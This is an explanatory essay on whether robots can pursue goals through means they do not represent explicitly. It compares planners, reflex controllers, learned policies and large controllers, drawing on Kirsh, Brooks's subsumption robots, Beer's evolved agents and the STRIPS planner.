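# Whether robots can pursue goals through means they do not represent explicitly

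## When does a robot pursue a goal, and when does it represent the means?

Goal-directed behaviour tends towards a particular result and adjusts when something gets in the way. Animals show it, and so do many machines, from thermostats to warehouse robots. Some of these machines hold facts about the effects of their actions and use those facts to work out what to do next. Others hold no such facts in any form an engineer could point to, yet they often reach the same results. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have disagreed since the 1940s about which of these machines really pursue goals, and about what it takes for a machine to hold a fact "explicitly".

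One example illustrates both questions. A robot in an office building must keep its battery above 20 per cent. Its charger is behind a closed door, and a button on the wall opens the door.

### Four ways to build the robot

An engineer could give the robot a **planner**, a program that searches through the predicted results of actions for a sequence that reaches the goal. Its memory would hold entries such as "pressing the button opens the door", "driving forward through the open door leads to the charger" and "docking raises the battery". When the charge falls to 25 per cent, which leaves enough for the trip, the program works backwards from the goal. To raise the battery, the robot must dock; to dock, it must be at the charger; to get there, it needs the door open; to open the door, it must press the button. The robot then carries out these steps in reverse order.

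A set of reflex rules could do the same job. This is a **reactive controller**, which picks each action from current readings, with little memory and no prediction. Four rules might be enough, with earlier rules overriding later ones:

1. If the charging contacts are live, stay put until the battery reads 90.
2. If the battery is below 25 and an open door is in view, drive through it and on to the charger.
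3. If the battery is below 25 and the button is in view, drive up to it and push.
4. If the battery is below 25 and neither is in view, follow the wall.

The rules don't state any connection between the button and the door. The engineer knew about the connection and used it to decide what the rules should be, and the robot follows those rules.

A third robot learns by trial and error. A training program gives it a reward for every minute the battery stays above 20 per cent and a penalty whenever it drops below. Over thousands of runs, mostly in simulation, the robot becomes more likely to repeat actions that tended to come before reward. In the simplest version, the result is a table of **cached values**, which are stored scores of how well an action has worked in a situation, with no record of why. The action "press" ends up with a high score for the situation in which the robot is beside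 the button and its battery is low.

The last robot runs on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network trained on recordings of many robots doing many jobs. The network takes in camera images and an instruction in words ("go and charge") and outputs movements. Nobody wrote the fact about the button into it, and we can't tell from the training method alone whether the network learned that fact.

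On an ordinary day, all four robots would look much the same to an onlooker. When the battery gets low, the robot goes to the wall, the door opens, and the robot charges.

### Goal, state and link

Keeping the battery above 20 per cent is a **maintenance goal**, a condition to keep true over time. Getting to the charger is an **achievement goal**, which is complete once its condition is met. Each trip to the charger serves the maintenance goal, which is never complete. This matters because several definitions of goal pursuit assume that a goal can be completed.

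A **means-ends link** is the fact that a given action, in given circumstances, leads to a result that serves the goal. That the button opens the door is such a fact. A **policy** is the rule, written or learned, that maps what an agent observes (and its goal, if it has been given one) to an action. A **world model** is something inside the agent that predicts what state will follow from a state and an action. Writing *o* for the observation, *g* for the goal, *s* for the state and *a* for the action, the two have different shapes:

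- policy: π(*o*, *g*) = *a*
- world model: *f*(*s*, *a*) = *s*′, where *s*′ is the next state

One entry in *f* records that pressing the button opens a closed door. A policy outputs only actions, so it can choose the right one in every situation it meets without containing any entry that links an action to its result.

Engineers call a robot **model-based** if they built it with a separate world model and **model-free** if they built it without one. These terms describe only how the robot was built. A network from model-free training may still have learned something that functions as a model, which is why the large controller is a difficult case.

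A robot's knowledge of its task can include at least three distinct representations: one of the goal, one of the present state, and one of the link between action and result. The four robots differ in which of these they have.

| Robot | The goal | The present state | The link from button to door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A stored entry, "battery above 20" | A list of facts, refreshed from the sensors | A stored entry |
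| Reflex rules | The number 25 in three of the rules | Current readings | Absent; the engineer used it beforehand |
| Trial-and-error policy | In the reward program, which the finished robot does not need | Current readings, perhaps some memory | No entry; only a high score for pressing |
| Large controller | The worded instruction | Inner activity computed from the images | Unknown until somebody looks |

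Having a goal, representing the present state, and representing what causes what do not guarantee one another. A thermostat has a goal (its set point) and a repre­sentation of the present state (its temperature reading), but no information about what its boiler does. A physics simulator represents many links between causes and effects but has no goal. A floor plan with the charger marked on it represents the present state but doesn't predict what pressing a button would change, so it is not a world model in the sense used here. Someone who finds "door closed" represented in a network's internal activity has therefore found a representation of the present state, but has not yet shown that the network represents what the button does.

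### What "explicit" can mean

It seems clear that the planner's entry represents the means explicitly and that the table of scores does not, but it is harder to explain why. In everyday psychology, explicit knowledge is what a person can put into words, a definition that helps little with robots.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh gave the question its best-known treatment. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that people rely too heavily on the printed word as a model of explicitness. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, lists the four properties of words that Kirsh had in mind: a word has a definite place, it keeps its meaning when moved, that meaning is definite, and anyone who knows the language gets it without working it out. Kirsh considered the last property the most important. He wrote that explicitness has "more to do with what is present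 in a process sense" than with structure.

A program could store the threshold in the example as "20" or as "the cube root of 8,000". The two are the same number, but the system has to calculate the second before it can compare it with a battery reading. Kirsh proposed that the less work of this kind a system has to do, the more explicit the information is for that system. For a robot with a stored table of cube roots, the two forms would be almost equally explicit. He then replaced the four properties of words with stricter conditions. A symbol must be easy to separate from its neighbours, trivial to identify, and readable in constant time, meaning in a fixed number of steps. Taken strictly, the constant-time condition seems to exclude too much, since longer sentences take longer to understand and most of ordinary language would fail it.

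Steiner contrasts this "procedural" view with an older one, which he finds in the work of Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They count a content as explicit when a distinct physical symbol encodes it through its form, even if the rest of the system cannot access it. Steiner thinks this requires brains to be more neatly organised than they are. He also objects that the procedural view does not count information as explicit if it affects behaviour from within one specialised module, because other processes cannot reach it. And he thinks the procedural view blurs the difference between information a system could call up and information it is using now.

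Steiner's own definition requires a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that one content. The structure may share parts with others but may not coincide completely with another. This rules out most of what a network holds in its connection weights (the numbers that training adjusts), since each weight helps store many things at once. Steiner adds that such information can still affect behaviour. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit information*, had already described several ways a computer program can contain information that it does not explicitly represent. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes a position between the structural and the process views and treats explicitness as a matter of degree, which is probably sensible for machines too.

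For a robot these considerations boil down to a working test. Can one **read** the item, **reuse** it and **edit** it by itself?

The planner's entry about the button passes the test. An engineer can print it, and the program can use it for a purpose nobody had in mind when storing it, such as letting out a visitor stuck behind the door. If a technician replaces the button with a lever, changing that one entry changes every plan that goes through the door.

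An engineer can read the reflex rules, so they are explicit *as rules*. But rule 3 contains only "in this situation, push", with no item about the door. Letting the visitor out would take a new rule, and swapping the button for a lever would mean finding and rewriting every rule that relied on the button. The table of cached values has the same problem, and a further drawback is that its scores came from training and nobody chose them.

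This test is stricter than Steiner's definition in one respect, since an entry "button opens door" that only the docking routine could read would count as explicit for him but fail on reuse here. It is looser in another, since the planner's entry passes even while the robot is vacuuming and not using it. Both differences seem right for robots, where explicitness matters largely because of what people and programs can do with the item. A robot that fails the test may still have the information as an **implicit representation**, meaning information that someone could recover from the robot's behaviour or inner states although no separate item holds it.

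### Pursuit as correction

None of this settles whether the robots without the entry are *pursuing* anything. In an influential early answer, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed classifying behaviour by how an object's outputs relate to its inputs, deliberately leaving aside its internal organisation. They called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed to any final condition. A gun may serve somebody's purpose, but hitting the target is not intrinsic to how the gun works. A target-seeking torpedo is different because its remaining distance to the target controls what it does next. Rosenblueth and his colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour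 like this, which is steered through negative feedback by the error (the gap between the present state and the goal).

All four battery robots qualify, as long as new sensor readings guide their movements. A fifth robot that drives eleven metres at noon, extends its arm for two seconds and drives on, without using new readings, would not. Rosenblueth and colleagues would class it with their example of a striking snake, which moves too fast for information from the prey to alter the strike. They called such behaviour purposeful but non-teleological, which fits a little awkwardly with their suggestion that all purposeful behaviour may need negative feedback.

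Their scheme also distinguishes orders of prediction, which comes close to the question of means. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which they called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower also has to foresee the path of the stone. First-order prediction doesn't require foreseeing the results of one's own actions, so a robot could be "predictive" in their sense, say by anticipating where people will walk, without having a model of what its own actions do.

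One objection is that this account counts too many things as pursuing goals. A pendulum returns to its resting point after every push, but nobody thinks it is trying to. The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the criteria for purpose, the use of the word "correlation" and the claim that a system may reach a final condition, among other things. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". Taylor did find a weakness in the claim about a final condition, since a battery charge above 20 per cent is not final in any sense. This is easily fixed by defining the error as the shortfall from a band the robot has to stay within, and the rest of the account works unchanged.

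Ernest Nagel and Gerd Sommerhoff, who developed later versions, excluded the pendulum by requiring that the response not follow from the disturbance in an inevitable, law-like way. Physics determines how a pendulum moves when pushed, but not that a low battery sends a robot towards a wall, since a robot with different rules would have gone elsewhere. The condition may not exclude every awkward case.

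Philosophers also distinguish *implicit* from *explicit* goals. An implicit goal is purely a matter of cause and effect, in that the behaviour converges on a result from many starting points and despite many disturbances. An explicit goal requires a representation of the goal state. Either kind can exist without the other. Reaching the charger is an implicit goal of the reflex robot, even though its rules don't represent being there as a goal. A planner with a broken wheel still has an explicit goal, but its behaviour no longer converges on it. A goal that nothing could reach, such as keeping the battery full for ever without charging, seems to need an explicit representation, because there is no convergence to identify it by. Observing one successful trip is not enough to identify an implicit goal, so an observer has to move the robot, block its path and watch again.

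### Pursuit as a useful description

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that may be interpreted as directed at a goal, and admitted that this was vague. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also based his account on interpretation. In what he calls the intentional stance, we treat a system as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what those beliefs and desires make sensible. If the predictions are accurate and take less work than predictions from the wiring, then the system has goals in the only sense Dennett thinks worth having. One of his examples is a chess program that somebody describes as thinking it should get its queen out early. No line of the program need contain that advice, because the tendency results from everything else the program does.

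This looks too generous. One could describe a lectern as wanting to stay exactly where it is, and the prediction would never fail. Dennett's reply is that the description has to earn its place. Nobody predicts anything about a lectern by giving it desires that they could not predict without them, whereas someone who tries to predict a chess program from its circuits will get nowhere before the game ends. He also insists that the pattern an observer picks up is really there to be found, even though it takes a certain point of view to see it. (Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues have since proved a theorem about agents in which an observer's interpretation plays a comparable part.)

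On this view all four robots have a goal, but describing them that way predicts the behavior of some better than others. Suppose an onlooker assumes that the reflex robot wants to charge and believes that the button opens the door. The onlooker's predictions are correct until the button breaks. The onlooker then expects the robot to give up on the button and look for help, but it keeps pushing until its battery is flat. Predicting that requires knowing the robot's rules. The description works for longer with the planner, at least if the planner's memory holds another way through the door. The large controller is hard to classify because nobody knows in advance where the description will fail, and finding out takes a lot of testing.

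### Pursuit as self-maintenance

Some philosophers think a goal that an observer or designer attributes to a machine is the wrong kind of goal. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama start from a problem with treating goals simply as attractors, the states a system tends to settle into. If a system's goal is whatever state it ends up in, the system can never fail. And since every living thing dies, death would be the goal of life. They conclude that an account of goal pursuit must allow for error, and they set three requirements.

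The first is *initiation*: the goal has to shape the behaviour from its start. When someone out walking comes across a 50-euro note, bending down to pick it up is directed at the note, but the walk that led there was not. The second is *modulatory execution*: the agent compensates for small disturbances and switches to another strategy when something blocks the way. The last is *meaningful termination*. On success, the agent moves on to something else that fits with its other goals. On failure, it tries again with adjustments, tries a different method, or abandons the goal in a way that affects what it does next. Blind repetition, such as a faulty washing machine cycling through the same programme, counts against goal pursuit.

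For Barandiaran and Rama, an agent can fail to reach a goal and still be pursuing it. Their main case is a well-known mistake in infants of about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at B while the infant watches, and after a delay of a few seconds the infant reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama think the infant is really pursuing the goal but fails to coordinate two memories: the motor memory of earlier reaches, which pulls towards A, and the short-term memory of the toy, which pulls towards B. A trial-and-error robot whose button has moved to the opposite wall might make a similar-looking mistake. On their view, we would need to see what it did next to tell whether it was pursuing a goal.

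On their account, a robot needs no stored list of means. Goals form a nested network in which lower goals serve higher ones. Some lower goals are required jointly (the robot must have the door open *and* reach the charger), while others are alternatives (press the button *or* wait for a person to open the door). But they write that none of the constraints that shape behaviour "need to be explicitly encoded". An agent can move through this network using only its dispositions.

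Even so, none of the four robots would pass. The planner may do well on the first two requirements, but the reflex robot fails the third when its button is broken, just as the washing machine does. The more serious problem is where the robots' goals come from. Barandiaran and Rama allow that an artefact may be "goal-directed" towards an end its designer set, but they deny that it is purposeful, because its success or failure makes no difference to it. A robot that halts after finishing a task might only have followed a sequence of instructions that an onlooker regards as a success.

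The battery robot stops working if it fails to charge, so one might object that charging is self-maintenance and that the robot is a bad example for them. They could reply that they mean something more demanding. In an organism, the activity maintains the parts and habits that produce it, and the organism falls apart if the activity stops for long enough. A robot with a flat battery sits undamaged in the corridor until someone plugs it in, and a designer chose its threshold of 20 per cent. The trial-and-error robot would come closest if it went on learning while in service, because what it repeated would grow stronger, and they grant even a single habit a basic kind of normativity. But they add that one habit by itself is more like a parasite than a subject.

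Another objection, which they credit to Matthew Egbert, is that some goals are out of reach, and it is unclear how an unreachable attractor could guide anything. They answer with the example of a migratory bird that still flies to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. This is only partly convincing, because the bird can still reach the place, even though whatever made it worth reaching is gone. Their other example, a musician who trains for a concert hall that no longer exists, looks more like a case of representing the goal.

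### Pursuit as belief and desire

Anthony Dickinson, a psychologist of animal learning, defines an action as goal-directed if a belief that it leads to a certain result and a desire for that result together cause it. By this definition, pursuing a goal requires representing the means. A goal-directed action should fade if it stops producing the result, because the belief changes, or if the result loses its value, because the desire changes. Psychologists test the second case by making a food unattractive to an animal that has learned to work for it. An action that continues despite these changes is a habit, even if it was useful when it formed.

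The planner satisfies this definition in a modest way. Its entry about the button serves as the belief and its stored goal as the desire, and removing either changes what it does. The reflex robot fails because nothing in it is about the result of pushing. The trial-and-error robot also fails if it has only cached values. A high score for "press" can make it press, but the score would be the same if pressing led to some other equally rewarded outcome instead of opening the door. We can't tell whether the large controller satisfies the definition without evidence about what it learned.

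The account requires no conscious thought or language, only an inner state that carries the information about action and result and causes the action. It can therefore apply to a battery robot, even if it sounds odd to say that the robot has beliefs. Dickinson's distinction between habits and goal-directed actions is meant to exclude some useful behaviour, because the two lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. An experienced driver brakes without consulting any belief about what brakes do, so her braking may well be a habit that serves a goal she has. This can make the account seem too demanding, since it sounds odd to say that she is not pursuing the goal of stopping.

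By Dickinson's definition, a robot cannot pursue a goal through means it does not represent at all, and no experiment could show otherwise. It could still do so through means it represents only implicitly, because his account requires the information to be present and to help cause the behaviour, but not to be stored as a separate entry that someone can read and edit. The table of cached values and the large controller both fail or escape the test for explicit items in similar ways. Whether they differ in the information they contain about the door depends on the machines, not on the definition we choose.

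## How can feedback and simple reflexes reach a goal with no stored account of the means?

A heater with a thermostat is about the simplest machine that reaches a goal without storing an account of the means. It has one action (heating the room), one reading (the temperature) and a maintenance goal (keeping the room at a set temperature). Simple arithmetic is enough to predict what it will do.

### A heater worked through

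For example, a room's heating controller might have a set point of 20 degrees when it is 5 degrees outside. The room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outdoor air. The controller subtracts the room's temperature from the set point to get the error, then runs the heater at 400 watts per degree of error, a ratio engineers call the gain.

If the room starts at 5 degrees, the error is 15, the heater puts out 6,000 watts and no heat escapes yet. At 15 degrees the heater is down to 2,000 watts and the loss has risen to 1,000, so the room is still warming. At 17 degrees the two are equal, at 1,200 watts each, and the temperature stays there:

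400 × (20 − *T*) = 100 × (*T* − 5), which gives *T* = 17

The room never reaches 20 degrees, because holding it there takes 1,500 watts and this controller supplies no heat when the error is zero. A larger gain narrows the gap without closing it. With a gain of 1,900 watts per degree, the room settles at 19.25 degrees.

The usual cure is a second term that adds up past error. Suppose the controller also supplies 100 watts for every degree-hour in a running total, where one degree-hour is an error of one degree lasting an hour. At 17 degrees the total grows by three degree-hours every hour, so the heater gets stronger and the room warms. It can settle only when the total stops changing, which means the error has to be zero. By then the total stands at 15 degree-hours and supplies all 1,500 watts. If the temperature outdoors drops to −5, the room cools for a while, the total climbs to 25 and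 the room returns to 20, although the device has no thermometer outdoors. (Some control theorists regard the running total as a small model of the disturbance, a claim that depends on theorems discussed later.)

The controller consists of a thermometer, a subtraction, two multiplications and a total. No part of it stores the fact that heating warms rooms. The designer used that fact to choose a plus sign. Suppose an electrician connects an air conditioner to the output instead of a heater. At 17 degrees the error is still 3, but the air conditioner takes 1,200 watts of heat out of the room while another 1,200 leak through the walls. The room gets colder, the error grows, and the cooling gets stronger until the air conditioner reaches its limit.

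A reader can't tell from "+400" that the device produces heat without already knowing what is on the other end of the wire, and the controller can't use the number for anything else, such as estimating how cold the room would get with the heater off. These are reasons not to call the plus sign the stored link, even though a technician who flips it makes the device work again. The size of the gain also reflects some of the designer's knowledge. A real thermometer lags behind the room, so too high a gain makes the temperature swing up and down instead of settling.

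The heater's task is easy in one respect because the error always determines what to do next. But a robot can't work out from a battery reading of 22 whether to turn left or push a button. When the goal is several steps away, something has to put the steps in order.

### Stacking reflexes

In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed the **subsumption architecture**, a way of getting long stretches of useful behaviour out of many small reflexes. He later wrote that his aim had been to build mobile robots with long-term autonomy. Earlier robots such as Shakey passed everything through a single chain, from sensors to a symbolic model of the room, then to a planner, then to the motors. Brooks instead divided the work by activity and gave each activity its own path from sensors to motors.

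The basic unit is a finite-state machine, a tiny program that is always in one of a few states and switches when a signal arrives or a timer runs out. It also has a few registers for holding numbers. All the machines run at once, with no central program, and send short messages along fixed wires. A new message replaces any earlier one that the receiving machine has not yet read. Connections between machines settle conflicts through *inhibition*, which blocks a signal for a short time, or *suppression*, which replaces it with a different one. An engineer builds the lowest layer first and tests it on the real robot, then adds a layer that can interfere with the lower layer's signals without changing that layer's machines.

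Allen, the first of these robots, had a ring of sonar range finders and three layers. The lowest layer kept it from hitting things. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object, with a strength inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and moved the robot in the direction of the summed pushes. A person one metre to the left therefore pushed four times as hard as a wall two metres to the right, so Allen moved right. A separate reflex stopped it when something was directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached and then scurry off.

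The second layer produced a random heading every ten seconds or so and added it to the pushes from the layer below, so Allen wandered without colliding. The third looked for distant open places and headed for them, overriding the random heading. Because obstacles kept pushing the robot off course, this layer measured how far the wheels had taken it and corrected the heading. Like the heater in cold weather, it worked on the remaining error and had no information about why the robot had swerved.

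Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing about a kilogram, used 57 such machines, most of them in six identical sets, one per leg. Its walk shows how separate reflexes can form a sequence. One machine signals each leg in turn to lift. Whenever a leg is off the ground, another machine swings it forward. A third adds up how far forward all the legs are and, if the sum is positive, moves them all back a little, which pushes the body ahead. A fourth lowers any leg that is up. No machine stores the fact that these movements carry the robot forward. Later layers used force sensors to adapt the steps to rough ground and heat sensors to make the robot follow people.

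Legs make this a harder test than wheels do. Keijzer (1998), in *Some Armchair Worries about Wheeled Behavior*, borrowed a distinction from the psychologists Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik between an animal's immediate movements, which differ every time, and their distant results, which stay the same. An animal repeatedly finds food, for example, but never with exactly the same muscle contractions. In most wheeled robots, a motor signal reliably produces one movement, so a designer can easily build in the link from "motor on" to "robot moves forward." Keijzer worried that researchers who start with such robots have skipped the core problem. On a leg, the same signal has different effects depending on the load and the ground, and Genghis needed feedback to cope with that.

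### The world as its own model

In *Intelligence without representation*, written in 1987 and published in 1991, Brooks argued that explicit models get in the way of simple intelligence and that it is better to "use the world as its own model". A robot with a stored model has to build it from unreliable sensors and update it when people move the chairs. The room itself is always up to date, so if the robot can look again whenever it needs a fact, a stored copy adds work and a new source of error.

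This depends on the robot being able to check its surroundings with little computation. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to Brooks in the same journal volume, stated the case for Brooks's approach with some sympathy before attacking it. A robot that has to get through doors may not need to recognise doors in general. In a building where all the doors have right angles, detecting a top right corner and a bottom left corner in suitable positions may be enough. That cue works only while the robot stays upright and the building has no other kind of door. The designer has to find such cues separately for each activity, which is hard work. In Kirsh's summary of the approach, "representation can be exchanged for control", so a robot that looks in the right place at the right time can do without stored facts.

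Kirsh gives a jigsaw puzzle as an example of a task that suits this approach. Finding a piece that fits can take a lot of looking, but the player can tell whether a placement is correct from the pieces and the gap between them alone. A correct placement never ruins a later one, so the player has no reason to think ahead.

### Herbert and the drink cans

Jonathan Connell, a doctoral student of Brooks's, tried the idea on a longer task with Herbert, a robot that collected empty drink cans from offices at MIT. *A colony architecture for an artificial creature* (Connell, 1989) describes Herbert's controller, which consists of more than 40 small behaviours spread over 24 slow processors. One group of behaviours used infrared proximity sensors to avoid obstacles and follow walls. Another used a laser range finder to detect can-like shapes and steered Herbert towards them. About fifteen behaviours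 ran the arm and hand, and others brought the robot home using a compass.

Hardly any of these behaviours communicated with each other inside the robot. Each read the sensors and sent its output to a fixed network that decided which output reached the motors. The steps nevertheless came in the right order, because each one changed something that a sensor for the next could pick up:

1. Herbert wandered until the laser system found a can-like shape, then turned and drove until the can was in front of the arm, where it stopped.
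2. The can finder sent no message to the arm. The arm behaviours monitored the wheels, and once the wheels had stopped turning, the arm began to search the space in front of the robot.
3. When sensors on the hand detected the can, the arm moved until there was a finger on each side of it.
4. The can now interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close.
5. The closing of the hand made the arm pull back, and Herbert could leave with the can.

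Herbert was flexible because it stored no expectations, whereas a planner would have stored the result of each step and checked it before going on to the next. If someone put a can between Herbert's fingers, the hand would close and the arm would pull back as if the robot had found the can itself. The lack of stored expectations presumably also left it open to mistakes that a planner would avoid, since the wheels can stop for reasons unrelated to a can.

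Connell designed Herbert's behaviours to store almost nothing for more than a few seconds, so the robot had no map of the offices and no list of desks it had already visited.

Brooks's 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess* reports that Herbert avoided obstacles, followed walls, recognised cans in real time, and found and lifted them on cluttered desks, but it gives no success rate for complete errands. Herbert is therefore good evidence that a chain of reflexes can do a job with many steps in an ordinary office, though it doesn't tell us much about whether such a chain would do the job day after day.

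### Reflexes without a designer

Both the heater and Herbert depend on a person who knew which means led to which ends and arranged the parts accordingly. But some simulated agents have controllers that nobody wrote, which suggests that the means need not be explicit anywhere, even in an engineer's head.

Randall Beer, a researcher in artificial life, built the best-known examples in the 1990s. Circles and diamonds fall one at a time towards an agent that can slide left and right along a line. The agent detects them with a few upward-facing distance sensors, and has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Beer used a genetic algorithm, which starts with small, randomly connected neural networks, scores how well each one does, and makes the next generation from altered copies of the better ones.

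In a 2003 study by Beer, the best agent scored about 97 per cent over thousands of random trials. It first moved under the falling object and then swept from side to side beneath it. If the object was a circle, the sweeps got smaller until the agent was in position to catch it, but if it was a diamond, they carried the agent away. Beer also swapped one shape for the other in mid-fall. The agent responded to the new shape if the swap came early and to the old one if it came late. For swaps in between, the outcome varied with the details, so Beer could not identify a single moment at which the agent decided. He had supplied the scoring rule but not the strategy, and nobody needed to know in advance that sweeping would distinguish the shapes.

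Evolved agents still depend on a scoring rule that comes from outside them. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) treats this as a limitation because the rule has no meaningful connection to how the agents' controllers work. It instead gives a version of Beer's task to a single robot that learns during its lifetime. The robot's controller is a network of units, only one of which drives the motors at a time. Each unit keeps a record of past trajectories (sequences of sensor readings and movements) that went from a certain range of starting states to a certain range of final states. The robot tends to repeat what it did before in similar situations. Trajectories get stronger or weaker depending on whether they support the rest of the network.

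The study uses bouncing a basketball to illustrate this kind of organisation. Pushing the ball down, getting ready for it and receiving it each set up the conditions for the next movement, much as Herbert's stopping set off its arm. The study's robot learned the discrimination task by combining random movements with repetition. The study describes the controller as working "without explicit representational mechanisms".

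That description needs qualifying, because the experimenters specified the network of units beforehand and so supplied part of the order of the steps. A stored trajectory also records that certain movements once led from one set of states to another. The controller uses this record only to repeat the movements, so the record still seems to fall short of an explicit link, but it contains more information about the means than the heater's gain does.

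### Foresight and absent objects

Kirsh accepted that reflexes can accomplish a lot, but argued that they need enough cues within reach of the sensors and a world in which locally sensible actions do not lead to traps, dead ends or endless loops. If a task depends on facts that the robot has to remember or work out, the robot cannot choose its action from current sensor readings alone.

He listed five kinds of activity that fail this condition. Some involve other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict. Others concern things beyond the senses, such as taking precautions now against a future danger. Following a recipe or taking advice requires an objective description of the situation, because the person giving the advice is somewhere else. Wrapping a parcel or making room in a refrigerator takes problem solving. The last kind is creative activity, including much of language, which present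 surroundings do not dictate.

Making tea combines several of these. Pouring and stirring could be reflexes, but somebody has to bring enough cups for the guests and arrange them so that the tray stays stable on the way to the parlour. While the tray is being loaded, the guests may be in another room, and the walk hasn't happened yet.

Kirsh argued that going back after a failed attempt is harder for a robot than a defender of reflexes might think. A robot that retraces its path sees everything from the other side, so it may have to recognise the back of a desk when it has only seen the front. Animals can get round this by smelling where they have been, and people can leave markers. Without such aids, the robot needs a record that does not depend on its point of view.

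Kirsh's argument about failure bears most directly on means-ends links. When the standard adjustments don't fix a broken radio, a repairer reasons about what could cause the fault. The same symptom can need different repairs in different sets, so a rule that maps symptoms to repairs won't work. A designer could in principle provide a reflex for every case, but the number of reflexes would be enormous, and the designer would have used concepts to work out the reflexes and their order and then "compiled his answer". Kirsh granted that a machine with a few internal states can cope with simple futures, but denied that it could cope with branching ones, where the right action in the same present situation depends on what comes next.

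Brooks argued, among other things, that retrieving facts and reasoning with them takes too long for most of what a creature does. Kirsh pointed out that people choose words from among dozens of candidates within fractions of a second. That shows conceptual processing can be fast in people, but it doesn't show that engineers could make it fast in a robot.

Brooks (1991) also argued from history in *Intelligence Without Reason*. He claimed that the design of computers had shaped the field's models of thought and led AI in particular directions, while intelligence in animals works quite differently. He added that human intelligence did not appear suddenly and that much of its foundation is present in other animals today, so studying that foundation might limit what theories of higher thought can plausibly claim. Elsewhere he noted that evolution took far longer to get from single cells to insects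 than from insects to people, and he saw this as a sign that moving and perceiving are the hard part.

The evolutionary argument is a reason to study reflexes first, but it doesn't show that reflexes are enough for planning a tea tray. Kirsh described Brooks's camp as claiming that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts, and replied that the figure depends on how one counts abilities. Whatever the percentage, one task that does need concepts is enough to leave a household robot stuck.

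### Internal state in reflex robots

Critics have also questioned whether these robots worked without representations. Kirsh observed that they were full of wires carrying signals that varied with things in the world, such as edges in an image and edges in the room. If varying together in this way is enough for representation, Brooks was using representations. He anticipated a similar objection in his 1987 paper, where he wrote that an extremist might say his robots had implicit representations. He resisted calling the robots' messages representations because they were numbers that meant nothing apart from the states of the machines that sent and received them, and because no process used them to reason.

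The distinction between states and links removes some of the disagreement. Allen's third layer kept track of how far the robot had travelled, and the machines in Genghis held the positions of its legs. Both robots therefore had internal state, but these were records of the present or the recent past, and none of them connected an action to its result.

Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in Brooks's laboratory around 1990, had no central planner but stored something close to an explicit record of which way led from one landmark to the next. As it moved along walls and corridors, it assigned each new landmark to a small behaviour of its own and linked that behaviour to those for neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, the behaviour for that landmark sent a signal through the links, and the robot used the signal to decide which way to go from wherever it was. Toto could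 reuse the same links for any destination, and it added new ones as it explored. The subsumption architecture therefore allows a robot to store the means, though most of the robots that used it didn't need to.

### The battery robot's four rules

The reflex robot from the office building works as Herbert did, because each of its rules changes the situation so that another one applies. Following the wall (rule 4) brings the button into view, and pushing the button (rule 3) opens the door right beside it. The open door then triggers rule 2, which outranks rule 3 and takes the robot through to the charger.

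If a visitor has left the door open, the robot drives straight through without pushing the button. If someone shuts the door in front of it, the button is still in view, so the robot goes back and pushes it again. It handles both cases without any stored information about what buttons do.

Now suppose that builders move the button round a corner, ten metres from the door. The button still opens the door, and every part of the robot still works. The robot finds the button and pushes it, and the door opens out of sight. Rule 2 does not apply because the robot sees no open door. It still sees the button, so it follows rule 3 again and keeps pushing while its charge falls below 20 and then to zero. A planner with an up-to-date map would push once and drive to the door, because it could infer from its entry about the button that the door was open, even without seeing it.

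The engineer can repair the rules with a timer that makes the robot ignore the button for a minute after each push. Rule 4 then sends the robot along the wall, and if it turns the right way, it reaches the door. The timer records only that the robot has just pushed something, not what the push did. The repair works as long as the trip takes less than a minute, the wall leads towards the door, and the door stays open that long. The engineer has to check all of this again the next time the builders come.

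## Can the reasoning from ends to means be done beforehand and left out of the robot?

The engineer who writes or repairs the reflex robot's rules does its reasoning beforehand. A program can do the same reasoning if someone gives it the facts in a form it can search. Around 1970, engineers set up such a program for a mobile robot and let it control the robot directly. Researchers later asked whether the robot still needed the program once the reasoning was done.

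### Shakey and STRIPS

Shakey was a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a planner for this kind of work. The planner keeps a list of logical statements about the situation, such as where the robot is and where each box is. Nilsson and Fikes called this list a "world model", but it only records a state. The planner predicts the effects of actions using *operators*. Each operator has a name, a precondition that must hold before the action, an *add list* of statements that become true, and a *delete list* of statements that stop being true. A separate routine turns the wheels, so the robot's ability to push something is separate from its information about what pushing does.

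For the battery robot, three operators are enough:

| Action | Must hold beforehand | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | At the button; door closed | Door open | Door closed |
| Drive | At the button; door open | At the charger | At the button |
| Dock | At the charger | Charged | Battery low |

The rows can be this short because STRIPS assumes that anything an operator does not mention stays as it was, so the entry for the button can ignore the charger and the furniture. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed separate statements to cover everything an action left alone, for example that driving across a room does not move the boxes. The system might then have to prove after every move that a box was still where it had been. Keeping track of what stays the same is known as the *frame problem*.

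A planner can work backwards through the table with one rule, which applies as long as the action does not undo something else that the plan still needs:

needed before = (needed after − what the action makes true) + what the action requires

Starting from "charged", the rule gives:

- before docking: at the charger
- before driving: at the button, door open
- before pressing: at the button, door closed

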